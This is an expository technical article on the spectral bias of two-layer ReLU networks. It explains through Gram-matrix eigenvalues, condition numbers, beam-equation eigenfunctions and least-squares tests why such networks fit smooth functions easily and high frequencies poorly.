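# Spectral bias of shallow neural networks: why they fit smooth functions easily and struggle with high frequencies

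## Two-layer networks, frequencies and the Gram matrix

Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks to represent and learn slowly varying functions more easily than rapidly oscillating ones. A neural network here is a formula with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes until the output matches some data. The bias appears even in the simplest kind, the two-layer or shallow network, which has one layer of "hidden" neurons between input and output. Mathematicians proved in 1989 that such a network, given enough neurons, can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. In practice, though, it fits gentle curves very well and fast waves badly, and past a certain width extra neurons stop helping. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Why Shallow Networks Struggle to Approximate and Learn High Frequencies*, attribute this to the neurons being too similar. Their explanation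 uses some linear algebra and a little Fourier analysis.

### The network as a bent line

A two-layer network computes

h(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x − b₁) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x − bₙ) + c.

Each of the n terms is a neuron, and n is the width. Neuron i multiplies the input x by its weights wᵢ, subtracts its bias bᵢ, and applies a fixed activation function σ to the result. The output weights aᵢ set how much each neuron contributes, and c shifts the curve up or down. The most common activation is the ReLU, σ(x) = max(x, 0), which returns zero for negative inputs and returns positive inputs unchanged.

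For a single input x between −1 and 1, the formula simplifies further. A positive wᵢ only rescales the neuron, so aᵢ can absorb it, and a left-facing ReLU equals a right-facing one minus a straight line. This leaves a sum of terms aᵢσ(x − bᵢ), each flat up to bᵢ and sloped after it. From left to right, the graph of the sum starts level, bends to slope a₁ at the first bias, then to slope a₁ + a₂ at the next, and so on. The graph is a chain of straight segments with a kink at every bias, and we can produce any such chain with those kinks by choosing the aᵢ.

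Engineers also build these chains from the finite element basis, or hat basis, which consists of tent-shaped functions on a grid, each rising from zero to one and back to zero over two neighbouring grid cells. Hats and ReLU neurons on the same grid produce exactly the same curves, but can require very different weights. To make one hat on a grid with spacing 0.002, which is about what a thousand neurons give, the network needs three neurons with output weights 500, −1,000 and 500. If the hat sits at the middle of the interval, those neurons contribute about 501, −1,000 and 499 at the far right end, and these large values must cancel because the hat is zero there.

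In general, the output weights follow the second derivative of the target, since a kink is a change of slope. A wave that oscillates ten times as fast at the same height has a second derivative a hundred times as large.

### What a frequency is

Fourier analysis expresses a function on [−1, 1] as a sum of waves, cos(kπx) and sin(kπx), with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each wave, called a mode, completes k full oscillations over the interval, so higher modes oscillate faster. Here we loosely call a function smooth if the first few modes account for nearly all of it.

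A function can contain high modes without oscillating. The function arctan(25x), a standard test case in this subject, rises steadily from about −1.53 to 1.53, but half of that rise takes place between x = −0.04 and x = 0.04. A slow wave of moderate height cannot be so steep, so building the step requires many waves that rise together at zero and cancel one another elsewhere, and some of these must be fast. On the whole real line, the component of arctan(25x) with angular frequency ω has a size proportional to e^(−ω/25)/ω. Up to ω of about 25, or k of about 8, the step is hard to tell from a true jump, whose components fall only as 1/ω. Beyond that, the exponential decline takes hold, but modes with k in the twenties and thirties still matter for getting several digits correct. A network that misses high modes will therefore blur a steep step as well as flatten a fast wave.

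### What the universal approximation theorem promises

*Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Cybenko, 1989) proves one of several versions of the 1989 result. It shows that, for any continuous activation that tends to 0 on the far left and 1 on the far right, finite sums of neurons can approximate every continuous function on the unit cube to within any tolerance, everywhere on the cube. The proof is by contradiction and does not construct a network. If these sums could not approximate some continuous function, there would be a non-zero weighting of the points of the cube under which every neuron integrates to zero. Very steep neurons act like indicators of half-spaces, so this weighting would give zero to every half-space, and Cybenko shows that only the zero weighting does that.

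*Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) reached the same conclusion by another route, for any non-decreasing activation that runs from 0 to 1, continuous or not. Neither theorem covers the ReLU directly, because it grows without limit. But one of the paper's example activations, a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 and stays there, is the difference of two ReLUs, σ(x) − σ(x − 1). Replacing each ramp neuron with two ReLU neurons therefore extends the 1989 theorem to ReLU networks, with twice as many neurons.

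These are theorems about existence, as Cybenko stressed. His result puts no limit on the number of neurons or the size of the weights, and he suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic and a target without noise, and it gives no method for finding the weights. Hornik and colleagues concluded that any failure in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the input does not fully determine. They did not list rounding error, which matters a great deal for high frequencies. Even with enough neurons, a noiseless target and a formula for the best weights, the computed fit can be poor.

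### Least squares and the Gram matrix

To see how, it helps to freeze most of the network. Hold the hidden weights and biases constant, which this literature calls working with fixed neurons, and adjust only the output weights. The aim is to make the squared error, the integral of (h(x) − f(x))² over the interval, as small as possible, where f is the target. This is the method of least squares, and with fixed neurons it needs no search. The error is a quadratic function of the aᵢ, so its minimum lies where all the derivatives vanish, and that condition is a system of linear equations, the normal equation

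Ga = f.

Here a is the list of output weights, and f on the right is the list of overlaps between the target f(x) and each neuron, fᵢ = ∫ f(x)σᵢ(x) dx. (The constant c drops out if one first subtracts it from the target.) Each entry of the Gram matrix G, Gᵢⱼ = ∫ σᵢ(x)σⱼ(x) dx, measures how much neurons i and j overlap.

An eigenvector of G is a list of weights g that the matrix only stretches, so that Gg = λg, and the eigenvalue λ is the stretching factor. If g is scaled so that the squares of its weights add up to one, λ is the integral of the square of the function the neurons produce with those weights. A tiny eigenvalue therefore means that the neurons almost cancel each other when given these weights. Solving the normal equation means splitting f into parts along the eigenvectors and dividing each part by its eigenvalue. Dividing by a tiny eigenvalue greatly magnifies any error in that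 part.

The condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. The relative error in a can be at most this many times the relative error in f. Some error is always present because computers store numbers only to a relative accuracy called machine precision, ε, which is 2⁻²³ (about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷) in single precision and 2⁻⁵² (about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶) in double precision. Once the condition number exceeds 1/ε, the components with the smallest eigenvalues may be only rounding error. Standard software then discards them by treating every eigenvalue below some fraction of the largest as zero.

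Two neurons are enough to show the effect. Take σ(x) and σ(x − 0.01) on [−1, 1], two ReLUs with kinks a hundredth apart. The closed formula that Zhang and colleagues give for the overlaps yields

| | σ(x) | σ(x − 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| σ(x) | 0.3333333 | 0.3283335 |
| σ(x − 0.01) | 0.3283335 | 0.3234330 |

The entries are nearly equal, and the correlation between the neurons is 0.99996. The eigenvalues are about 0.657 and 0.0000124, so the condition number is roughly 53,000. (Round the table to three decimals and one eigenvalue turns negative, which is impossible for a real set of overlaps.)

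If the target is the first neuron itself, the right-hand side is the first column of the table and the solution is a = (1, 0). Adding 0.0001 to the second number on the right, a change of 0.03%, moves the solution to about (−3.05, 4.11). The curve changes less than the weights because the two large terms mostly cancel, but its error still reaches 0.04, which is 400 times the amount added.

The eigenvector with the large eigenvalue is close to the sum of the two neurons, which looks like a single ReLU. The one with the small eigenvalue is close to their difference, σ(x) − σ(x − 0.01), which is a small step that rises by 0.01 between the two kinks and is flat everywhere else. Sharp detail depends on these differences between neighbouring neurons, which the computer computes least accurately. With many neurons, the same pattern holds across the whole spectrum, as eigenvectors with large eigenvalues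 produce slow waves and those with small eigenvalues produce fast ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that the condition number for evenly spaced kinks grows at least as fast as n³.

The ill-conditioning comes from the ReLU basis, not from piecewise linear curves themselves. Two neighbouring hat functions have a correlation of only 0.25, and their Gram matrix has a condition number of 5/3. On an even grid, the condition number of the hat basis stays bounded however fine the grid becomes. A hat basis and a ReLU network can therefore have the same best approximation, but a computer can find it reliably only with the hat basis.

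### Gradient descent

In practice, people seldom find a network's weights by solving a linear system. They use gradient descent instead, which starts from random values, finds the direction in which a small change to the parameters would reduce the error fastest, takes a short step in that direction, and repeats. Gradient flow is the idealised version with infinitely small steps, so the parameters change continuously in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Theorists prefer it because they can apply calculus to it directly.

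With the neurons fixed, gradient flow on half the squared error is da/dt = f − Ga, so the error along each eigenvector of G decays as e^(−λt), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. In the two-neuron example, the error in the sum shrinks to about a third of its size in 1.5 units of time, while the error in the difference takes about 81,000 units to shrink by the same factor. Gradient descent becomes unstable with steps much longer than 3 units, so it needs tens of thousands of steps to reduce the error in the difference that much.

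Full training also changes the hidden weights and biases. In principle this helps greatly, because the kinks can move to where the target bends. But it makes the problem nonlinear, so the solution with one exponential per eigenvector no longer holds.

### Two names and three claims

Two groups named the phenomenon within weeks of each other in the summer of 2018. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) called it spectral bias in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018) called it the Frequency Principle, or F-principle, in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, and noted in a footnote that another group had found a similar result at almost the same time. Xu and a larger group of co-authors later wrote in *Frequency Principle* (2019) that deep networks "often fit target functions from low to high frequencies" during training.

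The F-principle describes the order in which a network learns frequencies during training. Rahaman and colleagues used "spectral bias" more broadly, to include their finding that random changes to a trained network's weights destroy its high frequencies first. Both groups mostly trained networks with several hidden layers, so the theory for a single hidden layer explains a simpler, related phenomenon.

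Discussions of spectral bias tend to conflate three claims that need separate evidence. First, high frequencies are hard to represent with finite precision, because with fixed neurons, rounding error overwhelms the weights needed to produce them, whichever algorithm computes those weights. Second, gradient descent takes many more steps to correct high-frequency errors, even in perfect arithmetic. Third, high frequencies are unlikely to be found from a random start, because very few parameter settings come close to a fast-oscillating target.

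The two-neuron example separates the first two claims. Its condition number of 53,000 is harmless in double precision, and a direct solver returns both weights correct to about ten digits, but gradient descent on the same problem still converges very slowly. So an experiment in which a network learns low-frequency waves before high-frequency ones supports the claim about speed, but doesn't show whether the network could represent the high-frequency ones accurately with the right weights.

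To support the claim about random starts, Zhang and colleagues borrow the idea of a Rashomon set, the set of all parameter settings whose error is below a chosen tolerance. They bound the probability that randomly drawn parameters fall in that set. If the target oscillates with frequency ν in every direction, the bound shrinks like exp(−Cnν⁴), where C depends on the tolerance, the size of the target and the range of the output weights. (Their paper prints ν⁻⁴ in the exponent, but the underlying theorem gives ν⁴.) Doubling the frequency therefore multiplies the exponent by sixteen.

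The bound is so small partly because its exponent also contains the width n. The theorem concerns networks that average their neurons and have random output weights centred on zero, and a wide network of that kind is nearly a flat plane. Random weights are therefore very unlikely to fit even a gentle curve, though the odds are better than for a high-frequency target. The bound shows that good settings for high-frequency targets are rare, but it is much weaker evidence of how hard they are to reach by gradient descent. That difficulty again depends on the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix.

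## Theory: the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix

For ReLU neurons with fixed kinks on an interval, a short calculation gives the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix almost exactly. Zhang and colleagues let the number of neurons grow without limit. The matrix then becomes a function of two continuous variables, and its eigenvectors become solutions of a differential equation. The same equation describes vibrating beams, and its solutions are very nearly sines and cosines.

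### From overlaps to a differential equation

Suppose the kinks fill the whole interval from −1 to 1. The neuron with its kink at x and the neuron with its kink at y overlap by

G(x, y) = ∫ σ(z − x)σ(z − y) dz,

where z runs from −1 to 1. This function is the Gram kernel, and its values at n chosen kinks are the entries of the Gram matrix. The product inside the integral is zero until z has passed both kinks, so for x ≤ y the integral comes to (1 − y)²(2 + y − 3x)/6. (Setting x = 0 and y = 0.01 gives 0.3283335, the off-diagonal entry in the two-neuron table above.)

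An eigenfunction φ assigns an output weight φ(y) to the neuron at each y and satisfies

∫ G(x, y)φ(y) dy = μφ(x),

where μ is the eigenvalue. The way to solve this is to differentiate both sides until the integral disappears. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at the kink and is constant elsewhere, so its second derivative is a delta function, an infinitely narrow spike of area one. Differentiating G twice in x turns σ(z − x) into a spike at z = x, and the integral then leaves only the value of the other neuron at that point, σ(x − y). Two more derivatives turn this into a spike at x = y. After four derivatives the left side is therefore φ(x) itself, and the equation becomes

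φ'''' = φ/μ.

The fourth power can be explained after taking two of the four derivatives. At that point the left side is ∫ σ(x − y)φ(y) dy, which is the network's output u(x) when its output weights are φ. The second derivative of u is φ, so if φ is a wave of height one and angular frequency w, u is a wave of height 1/w². When φ² integrates to one, the eigenvalue is the integral of u², which is about 1/w⁴.

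Four boundary conditions select the solutions. A neuron with its kink at the right end is zero on the whole interval, and the overlaps shrink quadratically as a kink approaches that end, so φ(1) = 0 and φ'(1) = 0. At the left end no neuron has started to rise, so u and its slope are zero there. Since u = μφ'', it follows that φ''(−1) = 0 and φ'''(−1) = 0.

### The vibrations of a clamped beam

The same equation and end conditions describe the vibrations of a diving board, modelled as an elastic beam clamped at x = 1, where its height and slope are fixed, and free at x = −1, where no bending or shearing force acts on it. The general solution is a linear combination of cos(wx), sin(wx), cosh(wx) and sinh(wx), with w = μ^(−1/4). A non-zero solution can meet the end conditions only if tan(w)·tanh(w) equals 1 or −1. Since tanh(w) is close to 1 for all but the smallest allowed frequency, w₁ ≈ 0.938,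 the others lie close to odd multiples of π/4, with wₖ = (k − ½)π/2 to within half a per cent for k ≥ 2.

| k | wₖ | full oscillations on [−1, 1] | μₖ | μₖ/μ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.938 | 0.30 | 1.29 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.35 | 0.75 | 0.033 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 3.93 | 1.25 | 0.0042 | 0.0032 |
| 10 | 14.9 | 4.75 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 156 | 49.75 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ |

For large k, μₖ approaches (kπ/2)⁻⁴. The eigenvalues sum to 4/3, and the first makes up 97% of that. Its eigenfunction completes less than a third of an oscillation. With output weights of unit total size, the network produces the first mode at a size of 1.14 and the hundredth at 0.00004.

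Each eigenfunction is proportional to a sine or cosine minus a hyperbolic term. For odd k, φ is proportional to sin(wx) − cosh(wx)·sin(w)/cosh(w), and for even k to cos(wx) − sinh(wx)·cos(w)/sinh(w). (The paper lists these two forms with odd and even k swapped.) The hyperbolic term matters only within about 1/w of the ends, and this distance shrinks as k grows. Zhang and colleagues prove that the root-mean-square gap between φₖ and a pure wave shrinks at least as fast as k^(−1/2). The curve u solves the same equation with the clamp at the other end, so it is a scaled mirror image of φ. The curves that the network produces are therefore near-perfect waves too. Eigenfunctions 2k and 2k + 1 are roughly the cosine and the sine of the Fourier mode with k full oscillations.

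### Back to a finite number of neurons

A real network has n kinks, which lie 2/n apart if they are evenly spaced. Multiplying the Gram matrix by a list of weights means summing over the kinks, which gives approximately n/2 times the corresponding integral. The eigenvalues of the matrix are therefore λₖ ≈ nμₖ/2. With a thousand neurons, the first, tenth and hundredth eigenvalues are about 647, 0.010 and 8 × 10⁻⁷.

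Doubling the width doubles every existing eigenvalue, so their ratios stay the same. The new neurons also add smaller eigenvalues, which correspond to higher frequencies. Rounding error scales with the largest eigenvalue, so the number of modes whose eigenvalues exceed it soon stops growing with the width.

Zhang and colleagues first prove, for nearly evenly spaced kinks, that λₖ and its approximation nμₖ/2 differ by at most a constant. This bound is useful for the largest eigenvalues but too loose for the small ones. With a thousand neurons, the fourth predicted value is already 0.55, so an error of order one could exceed it. They then split the kernel into its first m modes and a remainder, bound the error in each part, and choose the best m for each eigenvalue. This shows that the smallest eigenvalue is at most of order n⁻². The largest is of order n, so the condition number grows at least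 as fast as n³.

For even spacing the true growth is n⁴, and a simple curve shows why. The fastest curve that the kinks allow is a zigzag between 1 and −1 at successive grid points. Its square integrates to 2/3. Its slope changes by 2n at each kink, so it needs n output weights of size 2n, whose squares add up to 4n³. Dividing 2/3 by 4n³ gives 1/(6n³), which is very nearly the smallest eigenvalue. Since the largest is about 0.65n, the condition number is about 3.9n⁴. It passes the single-precision limit of 1/ε at around 38 neurons and the double-precision limit at around 5,800. (Some least-squares solvers work directly with sampled values of the neurons and never form their overlaps. They face only the square root of this number, which is of order n² and still grows without limit.)

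Random kinks give a larger condition number than evenly spaced ones. If the biases are independent draws from a smooth density that stays above zero, Zhang and colleagues prove that the condition number is very likely at least of order n³, up to a logarithmic factor. They suspect that uneven spacing always makes it larger than even spacing does, but do not prove this. The two-neuron example supports their suspicion for random kinks. Among n random points on an interval, the closest two are typically about 1/n² apart. The difference between their neurons is then a step of height about 1/n², so the smallest eigenvalue is of order n⁻⁴ or below and the condition number is at least of order n⁵.

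The randomness has little effect on the large eigenvalues. If the density of kinks varies by a bounded factor, each of these eigenvalues changes by a bounded factor, and they still decay as k⁻⁴. The modes change shape, oscillating faster where the kinks are denser. Their local frequency scales as the fourth root of the density, so doubling the frequency of a given mode in some region requires sixteen times the density of kinks there.

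In one dimension, the eigenvalues still fall as k⁻⁴ if half the neurons face left and half face right. They also fall as k⁻⁴ for the leaky ReLU, which has a small slope α instead of zero for negative inputs. Its high-mode eigenvalues are multiplied by (1 − α)², a negligible change for the usual α of around 0.01. A large α strengthens the spectral bias, because the largest eigenvalue stays of order one while the rest shrink. At α = 1 the neurons are straight lines and all but two eigenvalues are zero.

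### The same curves from a better basis

Hat functions on the same grid produce exactly the same curves as the ReLU neurons. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Hong, Siegel and colleagues, 2022) uses this to derive the n⁴ law without the continuous kernel. If each ReLU is scaled to rise by one per grid cell, the hats on a four-cell grid are the following combinations of neurons.

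| | neuron 1 | neuron 2 | neuron 3 | neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hat 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| hat 2 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| hat 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| hat 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows are shorter because the missing neurons would have their kinks at or beyond the right end, where they contribute nothing. We call this table C. Its inverse writes each neuron as a sum of hats, weighted by the neuron's heights at the grid points. For example, neuron 1 is hat 1 plus twice hat 2 plus three times hat 3 plus four times hat 4. The entries of C are never larger than 2, but those of its inverse grow up to n.

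A hat overlaps only itself and its two neighbours. Its Gram matrix has 4, 1 and 1 in the corresponding places, times a sixth of the grid spacing, and Hong and colleagues show that its largest eigenvalue is at most six times its smallest, for every n. The Gram matrix of the scaled neurons is

G(ReLU) = C⁻¹ · G(hat) · (C⁻¹)ᵀ,

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Since G(hat) is close to a multiple of the identity, nearly all the spread in the eigenvalues must come from the two factors of C⁻¹. Each row of C takes a second difference, the grid version of a second derivative. Two factors of C make a fourth difference, and two factors of its inverse undo one. So this identity is φ'''' = φ/μ again, in a form that holds for any finite width. Hong and colleagues also prove that the modes with large eigenvalues are smooth and those with small eigenvalues oscillate. They compare the integral of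 each mode's squared second difference with the integral of its square, and find that the ratio rises from order one for the first mode to order n⁴ for the last.

He, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *What Can One Expect When Solving PDEs Using Shallow Neural Networks?*, explain why a change of basis can affect the eigenvalues so badly. A rotation would preserve them, but C is not a rotation, so the two Gram matrices are only congruent. Congruence guarantees that both matrices have only positive eigenvalues, but it does not determine their sizes.

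Because the basis causes the spectral bias, Hong and colleagues predicted that a network with hat-shaped activations would not have it, and they trained such networks to test this.

Their proof requires the hats to shrink as the grid becomes finer, so that each always covers two cells. If the hats kept a fixed width while n grew, neighbouring ones would overlap more and more, and the large eigenvalues would again decline with the fourth power of the frequency. On an uneven grid, the condition number grows with the ratio of the largest cell to the smallest, but rescaling each hat to the same overall size brings it down to 3 or less on any grid.

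### More than one input

With d inputs, each neuron σ(w·x − b) is zero on one side of a flat crease and slopes upwards on the other. The crease is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. Zhang and colleagues work on the unit ball, with creases spread evenly over all directions w and offsets b. They cannot write down the eigenfunctions exactly, but they can still differentiate until the integral disappears. To do this they use the Radon transform, the mathematics behind CT scanning, which takes a function and returns its integral over every line or plane.

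Let φ(w, b) be the weights in an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ, and let u(x) be the function that the network produces with them.

1. The Laplacian Δ, the sum of the second derivatives in each direction, turns each neuron into a spike along its crease. So Δu at a point x is the total weight of all the creases that pass through x. This adding-up operation is the adjoint of the Radon transform.
2. The eigenvalue equation makes λφ(w, b) equal to the overlap between u and the neuron (w, b). Differentiating twice in b leaves the integral of u over the crease, which is its Radon transform.
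3. Applying the adjoint to both sides of step 2 and using step 1 gives λΔ²u on one side. On the other is u after the Radon transform and then its adjoint.
4. A classical inversion formula states that applying −Δ to this last function (d − 1)/2 times returns u, up to a constant c. The result is λ(−Δ)^((d+3)/2) u = c·u.

When d is even, the exponent is a fraction, and the proof needs an extra step to define the fractional power. −Δ multiplies a wave of angular frequency ω by ω², so the last equation gives λ = c/ω^(d+3).

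Four of the powers in ω^(d+3) come from the one-dimensional case, and the other d − 1 come from the directions of the neurons. The peaks and troughs of a high-frequency wave cancel along any crease that cuts across its ridges, so only neurons whose creases are almost parallel to the ridges can contribute to the wave. The creases must align with the ridges to within an angle of about 1/ω, which holds for a fraction of about ω^(−(d−1)) of all directions.

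Ranking the eigenvalues also requires counting the modes. By Weyl's law, the number of modes with frequency below ω grows as ω^d. The k-th mode therefore has a frequency of order k^(1/d), so λₖ falls as k^(−(d+3)/d).

| inputs d | decline by rank k | decline by frequency ω | effect of doubling ω | modes gained when ω grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k⁻⁴ | ω⁻⁴ | ÷ 16 | × 10 |
| 2 | k^(−2.5) | ω⁻⁵ | ÷ 32 | × 100 |
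| 3 | k⁻² | ω⁻⁶ | ÷ 64 | × 1,000 |
| 10 | k^(−1.3) | ω⁻¹³ | ÷ 8,192 | × 10¹⁰ |

In the second column, the exponent shrinks towards 1 as the dimension grows, so the eigenvalues decline more gently by rank. This happens only because so many low-frequency modes rank ahead of the high-frequency ones. The decline by frequency, which is what matters for fitting a wave, gets steeper with each additional input. If rounding erases eigenvalues below some fraction ε of the largest, the highest frequency left grows only as ε^(−1/(d + 3)), however wide the network.

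This result is about the continuous kernel, but a network with finitely many neurons has a finite matrix. For spheres, *Condition Numbers and Eigenvalue Spectra of Shallow Networks on Spheres* (2025) gives estimates for the finite matrices, with polynomial rates that match those of the continuous kernel.

### Smoother neurons, faster decay

The fourth derivative of the kernel is a spike because the ReLU has a kink. With a smoother neuron, the kernel must be differentiated more times to produce a spike, and each extra derivative makes the eigenvalues decay faster by one power of the frequency. For example, the m-th power of the ReLU has no corner when m is 2 or more. Its (m + 1)-th derivative is a spike, up to a constant, so in one dimension the eigenfunctions satisfy an equation of order 2m + 2 and the eigenvalues fall as k^(−(2m+2)). In d dimensions, Zhang and colleagues obtain k^(−(d+2m+1)/d)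 by a formal version of the Radon argument.

With each neuron divided by m! to keep the scale comparable, the hundredth eigenvalue of the one-dimensional kernel is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the ReLU, 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ for its square and 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for its cube. He and colleagues prove that the condition number for n evenly spaced neurons grows exactly as n^(2m+2), so it is on the order of 10¹⁶ for a hundred neurons with cubed ReLUs. They also computed the eigenvalues for a thousand neurons with m = 1, 2 and 3 in double precision. The values follow the predicted powers down to about 10⁻¹², below which rounding error dominates.

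B-splines, smooth bumps that generalise the hats, are again a better basis for the same functions. Each B-spline is a combination of m + 2 neighbouring neurons. For the squared ReLU, the weights are in the proportion 1, −3, 3, −1, so the combination still involves sharp cancellations, with one more term than for the hat.

As expected, rougher neurons handle high frequencies better. If each neuron is a step from 0 to 1, the same calculation gives φ'' = −φ/μ, and the eigenvalues fall only as k⁻². But a step has zero slope everywhere except at the jump, so the gradient gives no information about where to move it.

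Analytic activations such as tanh and the sigmoid have derivatives of every order, and Zhang and colleagues note that their eigenvalues fall faster than any power of k. With one input and a single fixed slope, the decay is exponential, because a polynomial of degree k in the bias approximates the neuron with an error that shrinks geometrically in k. However many neurons there are, they all lie very close to combinations of the same k + 1 functions, so the remaining eigenvalues are close to zero. The fast decay starts later for a steeper tanh, which behaves like a step until the waves are short enough to resolve its slope.

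### A 2026 analysis with fixed biases

Macià and Nakamura (2026), in *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases*, derive the fourth-power law by analyzing training. They study a ReLU network on the interval [0, 1] with fixed kinks and an added linear term b + cx, where b and c are trainable. In the continuous version, the correct weights for a smooth target are its second derivative, and b and c are its value and slope at zero. This solution is unique, unlike those of most neural networks, which have far more parameters than they need.

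Where Zhang and colleagues compare pairs of neurons, Macià and Nakamura compare pairs of inputs. Their kernel K(x, y) gives the change in the prediction at x when gradient descent reacts to an error at y. For x ≤ y it is

K(x, y) = 1 + xy + x²(3y − x)/6.

The first two terms come from the trainable line and the third from the neurons. (For any fixed set of neurons, the two ways of comparing give the same non-zero eigenvalues.) As before, inverting K means taking a fourth derivative. The end conditions differ slightly because the line can now lift and tilt the left end of the curve. In the beam picture, springs replace the clamp. This changes only the lowest-frequency modes, and the eigenvalues again fall as a constant times j⁻⁴.

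Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in mode j by 1 − 2ελⱼ, where ε is the step size. Macià and Nakamura prove that the total error goes to zero for any square-integrable target, even a discontinuous one. But after N steps, training has resolved only frequencies up to about (εN)^(1/4), so reaching a frequency ten times as high takes ten thousand times as many steps. The weights may not converge even though the error does. If the target has a corner, its second derivative contains a spike, and the weights keep growing towards it as the fit improves. In a network with finitely many kinks, the weights do converge exponentially, but the slowest rate falls as the inverse fourth power of the number of kinks. With a thousand kinks, removing the highest-frequency error takes on the order of 10¹³ steps.

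They also check the role of smoothness with an activation they propose called FReX, e^(−|x|), which peaks at zero and decays on both sides. Its overall shape differs from a ReLU's, but it has the same kind of corner, and networks that use it also learn frequencies only up to order N^(1/4). So the ReLU's unlimited growth does not cause the fourth power, which remains even when the neurons decay over a fixed distance.

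### Neurons that move

All these theorems assume that the hidden weights and biases are fixed and that the inputs are spread evenly over a known interval, ball or sphere. If the data are denser in some regions, the overlaps change, and so do the eigenvalues. Most of the theorems also require kinks or creases that cover the domain without large gaps or clusters. For localised neurons, *Geometry-Dependent Approximation and Stability Properties of Shallow ReLUᵏ Networks* (2026) drops the assumption of evenly distributed directions and biases and obtains estimates that depend on how the parameters are arranged.

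The larger gap is that the theory fixes the neurons, while training moves them. He and colleagues argue that studying fixed neurons still describes each moment of training, because it gives the best fit the current neurons could achieve and shows whether they carry enough information to guide their own movement. A network that cannot yet represent the fine detail of a target has little information about where its kinks should go. Macià and Nakamura add that in their own simple experiments, the learned biases ended up spread roughly evenly over the relevant interval. They give no measurements, but if this is typical, the theory for even kinks describes trained networks quite well.

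How much moving the kinks could help depends on the target. A steep ramp that rises between −0.04 and 0.04 and is flat elsewhere contains many high frequencies, and a network with evenly spaced kinks must fit them using modes with tiny eigenvalues. Yet two ReLUs with kinks at −0.04 and 0.04 produce the ramp exactly, and their Gram matrix has a condition number of only about 900. For this target, the eigenvalues of the evenly spaced network indicate how hard it may be to reach such a solution by training, but not what a trained network can represent.

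This shortcut does not work for a fast sine wave, which bends throughout the interval. A good piecewise linear fit needs several kinks in every oscillation, so the kinks must still be spread across the interval after training. The Gram matrix for kinks spread out this way has eigenvalues that fall as k⁻⁴.

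## Least-squares tests with fixed neurons

The fast decay of the eigenvalues, together with rounding error, limits how accurate a fit can be. To measure this limit without the effects of slow or unlucky training, Zhang and colleagues fixed the hidden neurons and solved for the output weights directly. They also repeated each fit with hat functions on the same grid. Both bases have the same best approximation, so any large difference between the two fits must come from rounding error.

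### Discarding the smallest eigenvalues

The standard way to discard small eigenvalues when solving Ga = f is the truncated pseudo-inverse. Choose a cut-off ratio η, find the eigenvectors gₖ and eigenvalues λₖ of G, and compute

a = sum of (gₖ·f / λₖ) gₖ over all k with λₖ ≥ ηλ₁.

The full solution has the same terms for every k. Leaving out a term with a very small λₖ removes its magnified rounding error, but also the target's component in that mode.

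Let uₖ be the curve that the network produces with weights gₖ. The integral of uⱼuₖ is gⱼ·Ggₖ, which is zero when j and k differ, so the curves are orthogonal, and dropping one from the fit does not change the coefficients of the others. The uₖ are very nearly sines and cosines, and their eigenvalues fall with frequency, so the truncated fit is a low-pass filter that leaves low frequencies unchanged and removes high ones.

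We can bound the error of the truncated fit. Suppose a list of weights z produces a curve within a distance e of the target. Truncation removes the parts of that curve along the discarded modes, and these parts have a total size of at most √(ηλ₁)·|z|. The error is therefore at most e + √(ηλ₁)·|z|. *Frames and numerical approximation* (2016) develops this kind of bound for general redundant sets of functions.

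For evenly spaced ReLU neurons, the weights are the second derivative of the target times the grid spacing, and λ₁ is about 0.65n. If the target starts at zero with zero slope, the width cancels and the bound becomes

error ≤ grid error + 1.14 √η · ‖f''‖,

where ‖f''‖ is the square root of the integral of f''(x)². The condition number does not appear. A network can have a hopeless condition number and still fit a gentle curve very well, because a gentle curve needs only small weights. *Function approximation in numerically rank-deficient bases* (2025) makes the same distinction between the conditioning of a basis and the accuracy one can reach with it.

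The weights may be far from the exact ones. For a closely related system, He and colleagues show that the squared error in the solution is at least the sum of (gₖ·f/λₖ)² over the discarded modes, which can be large. This error hardly affects the fitted curve, because the weights in those modes nearly cancel.

### How many frequencies remain

Zhang and colleagues set the cut-off η with the common rule η = nε, which MATLAB also uses. The factor n allows for rounding errors that, in the worst case, add up across an n-by-n matrix. With one input, λₖ/λ₁ falls roughly as k⁻⁴, so a mode passes the cut-off if k is below about (nε)^(−1/4). The network also cannot have more modes than neurons, so k is at most n.

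The limit from the grid rises with n, while the limit from rounding falls. They are equal when n = (nε)^(−1/4), which gives n = ε^(−1/5), or about 24 neurons in single precision and 1,351 in double. Beyond that width, adding neurons makes the grid finer but also raises the cut-off, so under this rule the network keeps fewer modes. With a thousand neurons in single precision, it keeps about 10.

With d inputs, the same steps give a crossing at n = ε^(−d/(2d+3)) neurons and a highest frequency of order ε^(−1/(2d+3)). The theoretical limit, of order ε^(−1/(d+3)), is higher because it is derived for a threshold that does not grow with n, so extra width does no harm.

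| inputs d | frequencies per direction, η = nε (single / double) | neurons at the crossing (single / double) | frequencies per direction, η = ε (single / double) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 / 1,351 | 24 / 1,351 | 54 / 8,192 |
| 2 | 10 / 172 | 95 / 30,000 | 24 / 1,351 |
| 3 | 6 / 55 | 203 / 165,000 | 14 / 406 |
| 10 | 2 / 5 | 1,024 / 6.4 million | 3 / 16 |

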